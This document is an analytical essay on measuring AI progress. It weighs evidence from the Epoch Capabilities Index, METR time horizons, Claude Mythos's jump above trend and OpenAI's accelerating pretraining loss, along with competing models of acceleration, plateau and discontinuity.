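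On 12 September 2024, the fitted lines were at 132.6 for non-reasoning models and 137.3 for reasoning models. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts measured jumps in other technologies in the same way, but recorded only those equal to at least ten years of progress.

Faster growth soon mattered more than the initial jump. If the old trend line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, but the line for reasoning models reached 162. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point gap, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

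Pairs of related models show the jump more directly. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scored 133.1. R1, its reasoning version, came out less than a month later and scored 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher than the other. Each gap equals roughly a year of progress at the old rate.

Even so, the first reasoning models did not prove that the trend had broken. o1-mini scored 136.6, while Epoch AI's fit to non-reasoning models allowed for a next record of up to nearly 138. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, well above the upper limit, which had by then risen to about 139.

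### Why the date of the break matters

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 and estimated that progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses show the rate roughly doubling, but they suggest different causes. If the speed-up began in April, reasoning models can't have started it, because the first ones came out five months later.

The difference may come partly from how the two analyses treat the jump. When a fit allows a bend but no jump, its two lines have to meet, and the points gained in the jump move the bend earlier. The later analysis's two lines, if extended backward, cross in early February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. A fit without a jump could therefore place the break in April even if the jump came in September.

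The estimated speed-up also depends on where the data start. The earlier analysis used data back to December 2021, so it included the steep rise to GPT-4, which makes progress before the break look faster. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The later analysis begins with GPT-4's high score, which makes progress before the break look slower. The choice of starting point has little effect on a forecast for the next year, since the estimated rates after the break are only a point apart, but it has more effect on claims about how much AI accelerated and why.

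### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 shows that a jump can come before a slowdown. It scored 126.2 on the ECI, about 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the top position for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus eventually passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

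GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models, and Claude 3 Opus was about five months behind it. A forecast extrapolated from GPT-4's arrival would have been too high, while anyone extrapolating from the following year would have concluded that progress had stopped. Several models then raised the record before o1 took it to 142.7, about 16 points above Claude 3 Opus and less than ten months after it.

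Other companies' models also improved during the quiet year, though they remained below the record. The best score from any company other than OpenAI rose from 115 in May 2023 to 121 in August and 126.5 the following February. Much of GPT-4's long lead therefore reflects how far OpenAI had got ahead of other developers, though the scores from this period are uncertain by several points.

In the AI Impacts data on other technologies, discontinuities often coincided with changes in the rate of progress. Reasoning models fit that pattern, but GPT-4 does not. So a jump in AI is weak evidence about how fast progress will be afterwards.

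### How fast METR's time horizon has grown

METR's first estimate was that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The estimates changed when METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
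|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The revised-task estimate of the trend since 2019 still uses the original results for the oldest models. Doubling times were shorter on the revised tasks partly because the estimated horizons of old models fell and partly because those of new models rose. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore change the apparent speed of progress by about a fifth for the same models.

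The falling doubling times in each column may also wrongly suggest that progress kept accelerating. All the periods run to the latest models, so if progress sped up only once, in 2024, a period that started later would include less of the slow stretch and have a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI's earlier analysis did find a single speed-up in METR's data, with progress 40% faster from October 2024.

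Estimates for individual years are even less stable. In August 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump, despite the extra reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

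METR's older chart ended with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. Newsroom America reported that exponential improvement continued for some abilities, though models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. The 3.6-month doubling time is between the revised estimates for the periods from 2023 and from 2024, so it is not evidence of a further speed-up. However, the tasks have changed since then, so a close comparison is unreliable.

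The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

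A different kind of error could change the slope. If METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, their recorded times would be too short for those tasks, and METR would underestimate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Kwa and colleagues also note that the people METR timed know less about a project than its employees do, which makes tasks look longer, but are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter.

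### Is progress levelling off?

The same data can support a very different forecast. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR's researchers had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

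An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at the inflection point, which gives a way to check the result. On METR's revised tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 2 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 3.6 hours in August. An inflection between those dates implies a ceiling of roughly 4 to 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a ceiling that low is unlikely but still possible.

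Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two abilities are multiplied together, a new technology can keep total growth close to exponential as an older one levels off. Suppose each new technology raises performance tenfold over two years and then stops improving. If a successor arrives every two years, performance keeps growing tenfold every two years, but growth stops as soon as a successor fails to arrive.

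By this account, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Kurzweil also used successive S-curves, but he argued for continued exponential growth because he assumed that another breakthrough would arrive in time. Ge and colleagues forecast what happens if none does.

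The S-curve's better fit to past data is weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and squared them, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the comparison. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds 400 to the total error, while missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds only 4. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair and that their model has more adjustable values. They offer a plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have disproved exponential growth.

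METR's November update found no general plateau. It came only about four months after the two forecasts diverged, so it can't settle what happens over the following years. But the S-curve model does show that any long extrapolation of the trend assumes developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

### Is progress continually accelerating?

In *Jolting Technologies* (2025), the independent researcher David Orban proposed that AI progress is superexponential because its acceleration is increasing. The rate of progress is the first derivative of capability, acceleration is the second, and the "jolt" is the third, which Orban hypothesizes stays positive.

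This condition is too weak to identify superexponential growth. An ordinary exponential, C = e^(kt), has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is positive. C = t³ also has a positive third derivative, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Orban recognises that a positive jolt does not guarantee shorter doubling times, but still uses it as his main test.

A second quantity in his paper is more useful:

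J = (C × third derivative) / (first derivative × second derivative).

J equals 1 for an exponential, 3 for the simple hyperbola A/(T − t) and 1/3 for t³. A value persistently above 1 would therefore be much better evidence of superexponential growth than a positive third derivative.

Orban tested his method on simulated curves that he designed. It detected 85% to 95% of the jolts he had put in, depending on the amount of noise, and gave false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases. He acknowledges that a test on real AI data must wait for suitable records.

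The ECI is too noisy for such a test. Estimating a third derivative takes at least four scores, combined as

fourth − 3 × third + 3 × second − first.

If the errors in the scores are independent, the typical error in the jolt is √20, or about 4.5, times the error in a single score. The typical error in a recent top model's score is about 1.8 points, so the error in the jolt would be about 8 points. The index rises only about 7 points in half a year, so with scores half a year apart, the error would be larger than the progress between one score and the next.

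The ECI data from 2023 to mid-2026 are consistent with one bend followed by a straight line. A series of bends, or doubling times that kept shrinking on a fixed set of tasks, would be evidence of continual acceleration.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in ability. The re-analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian showed that this assumption fails on METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly rises.

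They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved, where METR had assumed a straight line, and tested both approaches on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The more flexible statistical models predicted success better on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the two approaches gave nearly the same results.

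The finding affects what "15 minutes" means more than the shape of the trend, even though the record horizon passed through this range around the time of the 2024 speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, those estimates matched METR's original results almost exactly. METR's straight-line assumption had happened to smooth out the uneven part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

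The problem could return with longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly once tasks last days or weeks. Where difficulty rises slowly with task length, modest progress would look like a leap, and where it rises steeply, real progress would look like a stall.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability*. He argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because no scale of AI ability has equal steps. On his view, the scores therefore can't establish that progress is accelerating.

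Lewis is right that a different scale could straighten the bend in 2024, because rescaling can stretch or compress any part of a rising curve. But some of the evidence depends only on the order of the models. R1 scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 on any scale that preserves that order. New records also became more frequent. Five models set or raised the ECI record in the 18 months before o1-mini, and 13 reasoning models did so in the following 21 months, though this count would also rise if companies released smaller improvements more often.

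### Time horizons inside AI companies

AI models look much less capable in AI companies' own work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work with extrapolations of METR's results, which he made by converting the same models' ECI scores into time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

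Naam attributes the gap largely to the kind of task benchmarks use. A computer must be able to score the results, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones common in everyday work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate.

His addendum discusses three objections. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. That could explain part of the gap, but even if the conversion made every horizon 2.3 times too long, the benchmark figure would still be 14 times OpenAI's.

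Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not published comparably detailed figures, and he calls on it to do so. His comparison therefore can't rule out a much longer horizon for Anthropic's models. But a lead at Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than their benchmark scores suggest.

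The third objection is that some of the internal tasks were impossible. Even a fairly small share of badly specified or unfinishable tasks could produce much of the gap at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If its 80% horizon without the impossible tasks would be a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's formula implies that including them cuts the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If 20% or more are impossible, the model can't reach 80% at any task length.

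A constant gap would also be compatible with exponential growth, since the internal horizon would only trail the benchmark one by some years. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. At METR's rate, it should slightly more than double in four months. Slower growth over such a short period is suggestive, but employees may also have given newer models harder work, which would keep the measured horizon lower. If the gap kept widening for another year on a fixed set of internal tasks, that would be strong evidence that benchmark trends overstate how fast AI is becoming more useful at work.

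## Trend data for 2026: Claude Mythos and OpenAI's pretraining gains

Two AI companies reported apparent breaks in their own trends in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend set by its earlier models. In November, OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as before. Each company measured its own models, partly on material that outsiders can't see, so nobody else can fully check the results.

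### How far Mythos was above the trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This version uses Epoch AI's statistical method but draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of these benchmarks link Anthropic's models to other companies' models, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of the public ECI.

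To see whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The result depends heavily on where the second line begins. The ratio is 1.86 if it begins at Claude Opus 4.5, with growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and 4.28 if it begins at Opus 4.6, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4.

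The higher ratio depends on a single new model, Mythos, the only one that came after Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced the two models two months apart, and a gain over so short a time looks very large as a yearly rate. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later, the slope after the break would have been about a third lower.

Mythos's distance above the earlier trend line is less sensitive to dates. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos scored 5.8 points above it, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. A one-month delay would have reduced that lead by only one month.

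Other estimates sound larger mainly because they include the progress expected at the usual rate. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the gain since Opus 4.6 at about six months of progress in two months. An outside analyst multiplied the 4.28 ratio by the same two months and got 8.6 months. Subtracting the two months of expected progress, as AI Impacts does when it measures a discontinuity, leaves about 4 and 6.5 months, respectively.

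On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about three months. Two companies' models beat the trend in one spring, which suggests that the trend itself may have been getting steeper. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

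### A larger model, a faster trend or favourable tests

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to him that the model was about five times larger. A bigger model brings gains sooner, but a developer can't keep increasing size that quickly, so the expected pattern is a one-time jump in capability.

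Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error. If Anthropic's models had all begun improving at about 29 points a year with Opus 4.5, in late November 2025, Mythos would be between 5 and 6 points above the old line, close to its actual lead, but Opus 4.7 would also be about 6 points above it. A jump specific to Mythos fits the two results better. However, Anthropic may have had too little time to apply whatever it had learned from Mythos to a smaller model.

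Anthropic's explanation is that its researchers made advances without much help from AI. It keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they were one-off gains or the start of a faster line of research.

A more ambitious explanation is that models are learning general skills of planning and correcting errors. If so, a model that can finish tasks that take weeks might soon manage tasks that take months, and time horizons would grow superexponentially. A reader of Todd's post objected that a junior programmer who can complete a major feature can't necessarily lead a project that takes years. METR's November update showed time horizons doubling every 3.6 months but showed no further acceleration.

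The choice of benchmarks could also affect the size of the jump, and Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos precisely. A few of its tests of AI research skills show how much the picture varies:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
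| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |

On the first task, Opus 4.6 doubled its predecessor's result and Mythos improved on that by about half, so progress shows no sign of a jump. On the other three, most or all of the progress came with Mythos. The lead measured by an index would therefore depend on how it weighted the two kinds of task.

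By one estimate, Mythos was roughly on trend when Anthropic's own scores were converted to Epoch AI's public scale. Because the estimate relies on those scores, it isn't independent evidence against a jump. A company that has been behind can also jump above its own trend while staying on the industry's, which Todd suggests may have happened here.

### The models after Mythos

Scores from later models can distinguish a one-time jump in level from a change in slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

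In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index with different trend lines. The recent trend rises about 29 points a year, roughly twice the old rate. dprkay agrees with METR that the old rate did not return after Mythos, as it should have if Mythos had been only a one-off jump. But dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The ratio becomes 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos, to allow time for its use to affect later models.

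Applying these possibilities to Anthropic's earlier line of 13.6 points a year gives the following leads over that line:

| | At Mythos Preview | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump only | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| No jump, 29 points a year since Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 13.4 | 21.1 |

All three cases give almost the same value when Mythos appears. Six months later, the jump-only case differs clearly from the other two, which are about 3 points apart. The error bars in METR's graph are large, so data to October 2026 can more easily rule out a simple jump than distinguish a change of slope from a jump combined with a change of slope.

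Opus 4.7's return to the old line was also temporary. By dprkay's fit, Anthropic's models other than Mythos have since improved at about 35 points a year, and Opus 5.5 came close to the Mythos line. This looks like a period of catching up, since a trend of 35 points a year would soon overtake one of 27 to 29. Anthropic could have used Mythos's answers to train its smaller models. The gain from Mythos therefore spread to the rest of the company's models within months.

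METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in its training compute. That seems to count against the larger-model explanation, but dprkay points out that METR may have meant only the change in slope. Mythos could also have been on Anthropic's long-run trend in training compute while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were below it. I think the evidence favours both a modest jump in level and a lasting increase in slope.

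### One doubling per company

In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the speedups in AI progress in 2024 and late 2025 reflect separate changes at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than continual acceleration. The pace of improvement doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but only in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. OpenAI then moved ahead of its competitors, so its trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and its trend became the industry's when it later took the lead.

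On this account, each company doubled its pace once. If the industry had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. The public ECI supports this view. The record among reasoning models rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to mid-2026, and did not speed up to the 28 points a year that a second doubling would have produced.

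nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which Anthropic adopted later. This would explain why the two changes were similar in size. It would also make another doubling less likely, because a company can adopt a method for the first time only once. Google, or any other company that came late to the method, should show the same kind of bend at its own date.

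Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. This explanation therefore works only if there was a delay between first using the method and using it on a large scale. Each company also has scores for only a handful of models, so estimates of when its pace changed are unreliable.

Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write its code. OpenAI had those agents too, so if this explanation is right, its trend should have bent at about the same time. On the ECI, nostalgebraist finds only the earlier bend, but OpenAI's pretraining data show a sharp change in early 2026.

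### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity (pretraining loss) of models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had held out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

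The old rate would produce a fall of about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026, while the new rate produces about 0.12 in nine months. Because the measure is a logarithm, a fall of 0.12 raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token by about 12%. Even small differences in average error can separate models of very different ability.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's chart that pretraining is still producing gains, contrary to a common belief. Anthropic's chief science officer then published the company's own curve, in which loss also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't measure what the model learns later from reinforcement learning.

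Pretraining loss can hide a speed-up in AI capabilities or make one look too large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A chart of loss would therefore have missed the speed-up that came with reasoning models. In February 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast, but the public ECI did not begin rising seven times as fast in the following months.

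Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 700. Its average error per token is 0.70 if the developer's system divides the file into 1,000 tokens, but 0.56 if it divides the file into 1,250. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models look better on this measure than they should. OpenAI's fixed test avoids this problem only if OpenAI kept dividing text the same way or adjusted for any changes. Because the test consists of code, a model trained on more code could improve on it without improving as much elsewhere.

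Pachocki nevertheless expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what those abilities will be. Experiments by Du and colleagues make his expectation plausible, because some abilities in their models began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. But their threshold of 2.2 was measured on different text, so it can't be used to predict whether something special happens near 0.7.

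### Delayed research and unused compute

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw proposes a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it had more computing power than its pretraining runs used. Around March 2026, close to the bend in the data, it finished a model known as Spud. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

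gw estimates that another five or six months passed between Spud and the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply the delayed research and then use the spare computing power in one or more larger runs. gw isn't certain this is what happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to account for the gains better than this one does.

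Some improvements also work better in larger models, so a backlog would become more valuable when scaling resumed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might save 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers testing it on small models would see little of its benefit until the company trained a large one.

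The size of the change gives a rough check on gw's account. Two missing years of progress at 0.022 a year would explain only 0.04 of the 0.12 fall since February. But the old rate looks slow because it includes the stalled years. The whole fall over the four years to November 2026 averages about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. Steady underlying progress at that rate, held back for two years and then released, would produce much of the pattern without research having become seven times as productive.

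On gw's account, the steep section is a level jump spread over several models. If so, log-perplexity should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and spare computing power. If it keeps falling by about 0.15 a year through 2027, the backlog will no longer be a good explanation. A lasting increase in spending on training could still account for part of such a trend, so OpenAI would also have to publish how much computation each model used for anyone to check this.

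### Measuring leaps in calendar years

Neither Claude Mythos nor OpenAI's pretraining gains meet AI Impacts' standard of ten years' progress in a single advance. Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Nine months of progress at OpenAI's new rate equals about 5.3 years at its old rate, which is a gain of about four and a half years after subtracting the nine months. Several models contributed to that gain.

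But hardly anything could meet the standard in a field that moves this quickly. Ten years of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate would be 136 index points. On the public ECI, which has a similar scale, the rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo in mid-2023 to the trend line in June 2026 was only about 49 points. To meet the standard, a single model would have had to improve nearly three times as much as the whole industry did in those three years.

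The result is even stranger for METR's time horizon, which doubles every seven months and so grows by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years. A model that could complete one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could complete tasks lasting 72 working years, a jump that no test could measure.

Measuring a jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to produce it makes leaps easy to find in slow fields and very hard to find in fast ones. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a sudden gain of about 10% counts as ten years of progress, but if it doubles every year, the gain must be about a thousandfold. The lack of a ten-year discontinuity in AI is therefore weak evidence that its progress is smooth.

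Another way to judge a jump is to compare it with the trend's usual variation. In the cost data that Farmer and Lafond studied, a fast-improving technology typically deviated from its trend by about nine months of progress in a year. Mythos's five-month lead would be unremarkable by that standard. But Anthropic's own models had stayed much closer to their trend line, so the lead was unusual for the company.

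Measuring progress by calendar year is still a good test of the boldest predictions. Decades of AI progress in a few months would mean a rise of hundreds of points on Anthropic's index, and nothing in the 2026 data resembles that.

### Large effects from small leads

A lead of a few months can have sudden consequences if it takes a model past a point that matters to users. Mythos's rise in the index was moderate, but because of its cybersecurity skills, Anthropic did not release it generally and instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software. It was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale.

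Another possible threshold appears in Cooling Tower, one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, in which an AI agent has to complete every step in a series to break into a network. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10, according to Epoch AI. The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the difference, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

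The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. If so, the increase would reflect a gain in speed rather than a qualitative leap. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos, it found one minor vulnerability, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools.

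Mythos was better at avoiding false alarms, partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to check each report. If one report in ten is correct, finding a real flaw takes ten hours on average, and the maintainer may reasonably ignore the tool. If one in two is correct, it takes two hours, and the maintainer may start using the tool every day. The model's accuracy could improve gradually, but the maintainer would still adopt it suddenly.

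## Recent results: faster work or a new kind of ability?

AI systems did things in 2026 that no earlier system had done, including settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades. That alone doesn't show a new kind of ability, because an old system can also achieve something new if it runs fast enough or in enough copies.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a *speed explosion*, in which processing becomes enormously faster, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines become enormously more capable. He calls them logically independent because either could happen without the other, and he stipulates that greater speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. He also imagines machines that each design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the newest machine would be 1,024 times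 as fast as the original but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers numbers as well as speed and quality. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is vastly smarter than a person, roughly as people are smarter than other animals, even if it thinks no faster. In the office that receives Hungarian letters, these correspond to faster typists, more typists and someone who reads Hungarian. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the other two, so the differences matter most in the short run.

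It may be hard to tell from outside whether an AI has only become faster or has gained a new kind of ability. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If their whole world speeds up at the same rate, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside can record the minds' activity and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind until their equipment can't keep up. By then the activity may look like random noise, so it's possible that nobody would ever observe an intelligence explosion.

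Slow motion does suggest a rough test. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, outsiders could follow everything in a recording played slowly enough, because the minds in it would differ from theirs only in speed and information. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are that close. The test also has a weakness, since a person can follow every step of a chess game or a proof they could never have found.

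Hutter concludes that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions up to a point. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, though on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer. However, Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

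### Humans and other apes

The human brain is the best-known natural example of a small change producing a difference in kind. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of cells, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet people have gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Speed does not explain the difference. Hutter says that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, even if nobody can pinpoint why. If tripling the size of a brain made people so much more capable than chimpanzees, a few more doublings in the size of a neural network might do something similar.

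Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* and the 2018 AI Impacts review both reply that evolution was not selecting for human achievements. Chimpanzees had to find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, and a talent for engineering would have done little for them. An ability that evolution has not selected for may be far below what is easily possible, so a small change can improve it enormously. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each model more useful than the last, and should already have found most of the easy improvements. This is a good reply for skills that developers can measure and train, but a weaker one for skills they can't measure, where easy improvements may remain.

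Another reply is that much of the human advantage comes from culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, both groups got about 68% right. On tests of communication, learning from others and understanding their intentions, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. At that age, the main human advantage seems to be in learning from other people.

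Adults also depend on what others have taught them. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. They had human brains but lacked the knowledge that people there had built up.

Culture could turn a small difference between minds into a large one. Suppose each generation invents 10 techniques and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The number of techniques levels off at 10/(1 − r), where gains equal losses. That is 100 techniques if r is 0.9, 1,000 if it is 0.99 and 10,000 if it is 0.999. Slightly better learners eventually have ten times as many techniques, but the growth is slow. If r is 0.999, they need about a thousand generations, or 25,000 years, to get nearly two-thirds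 of the way to 10,000.

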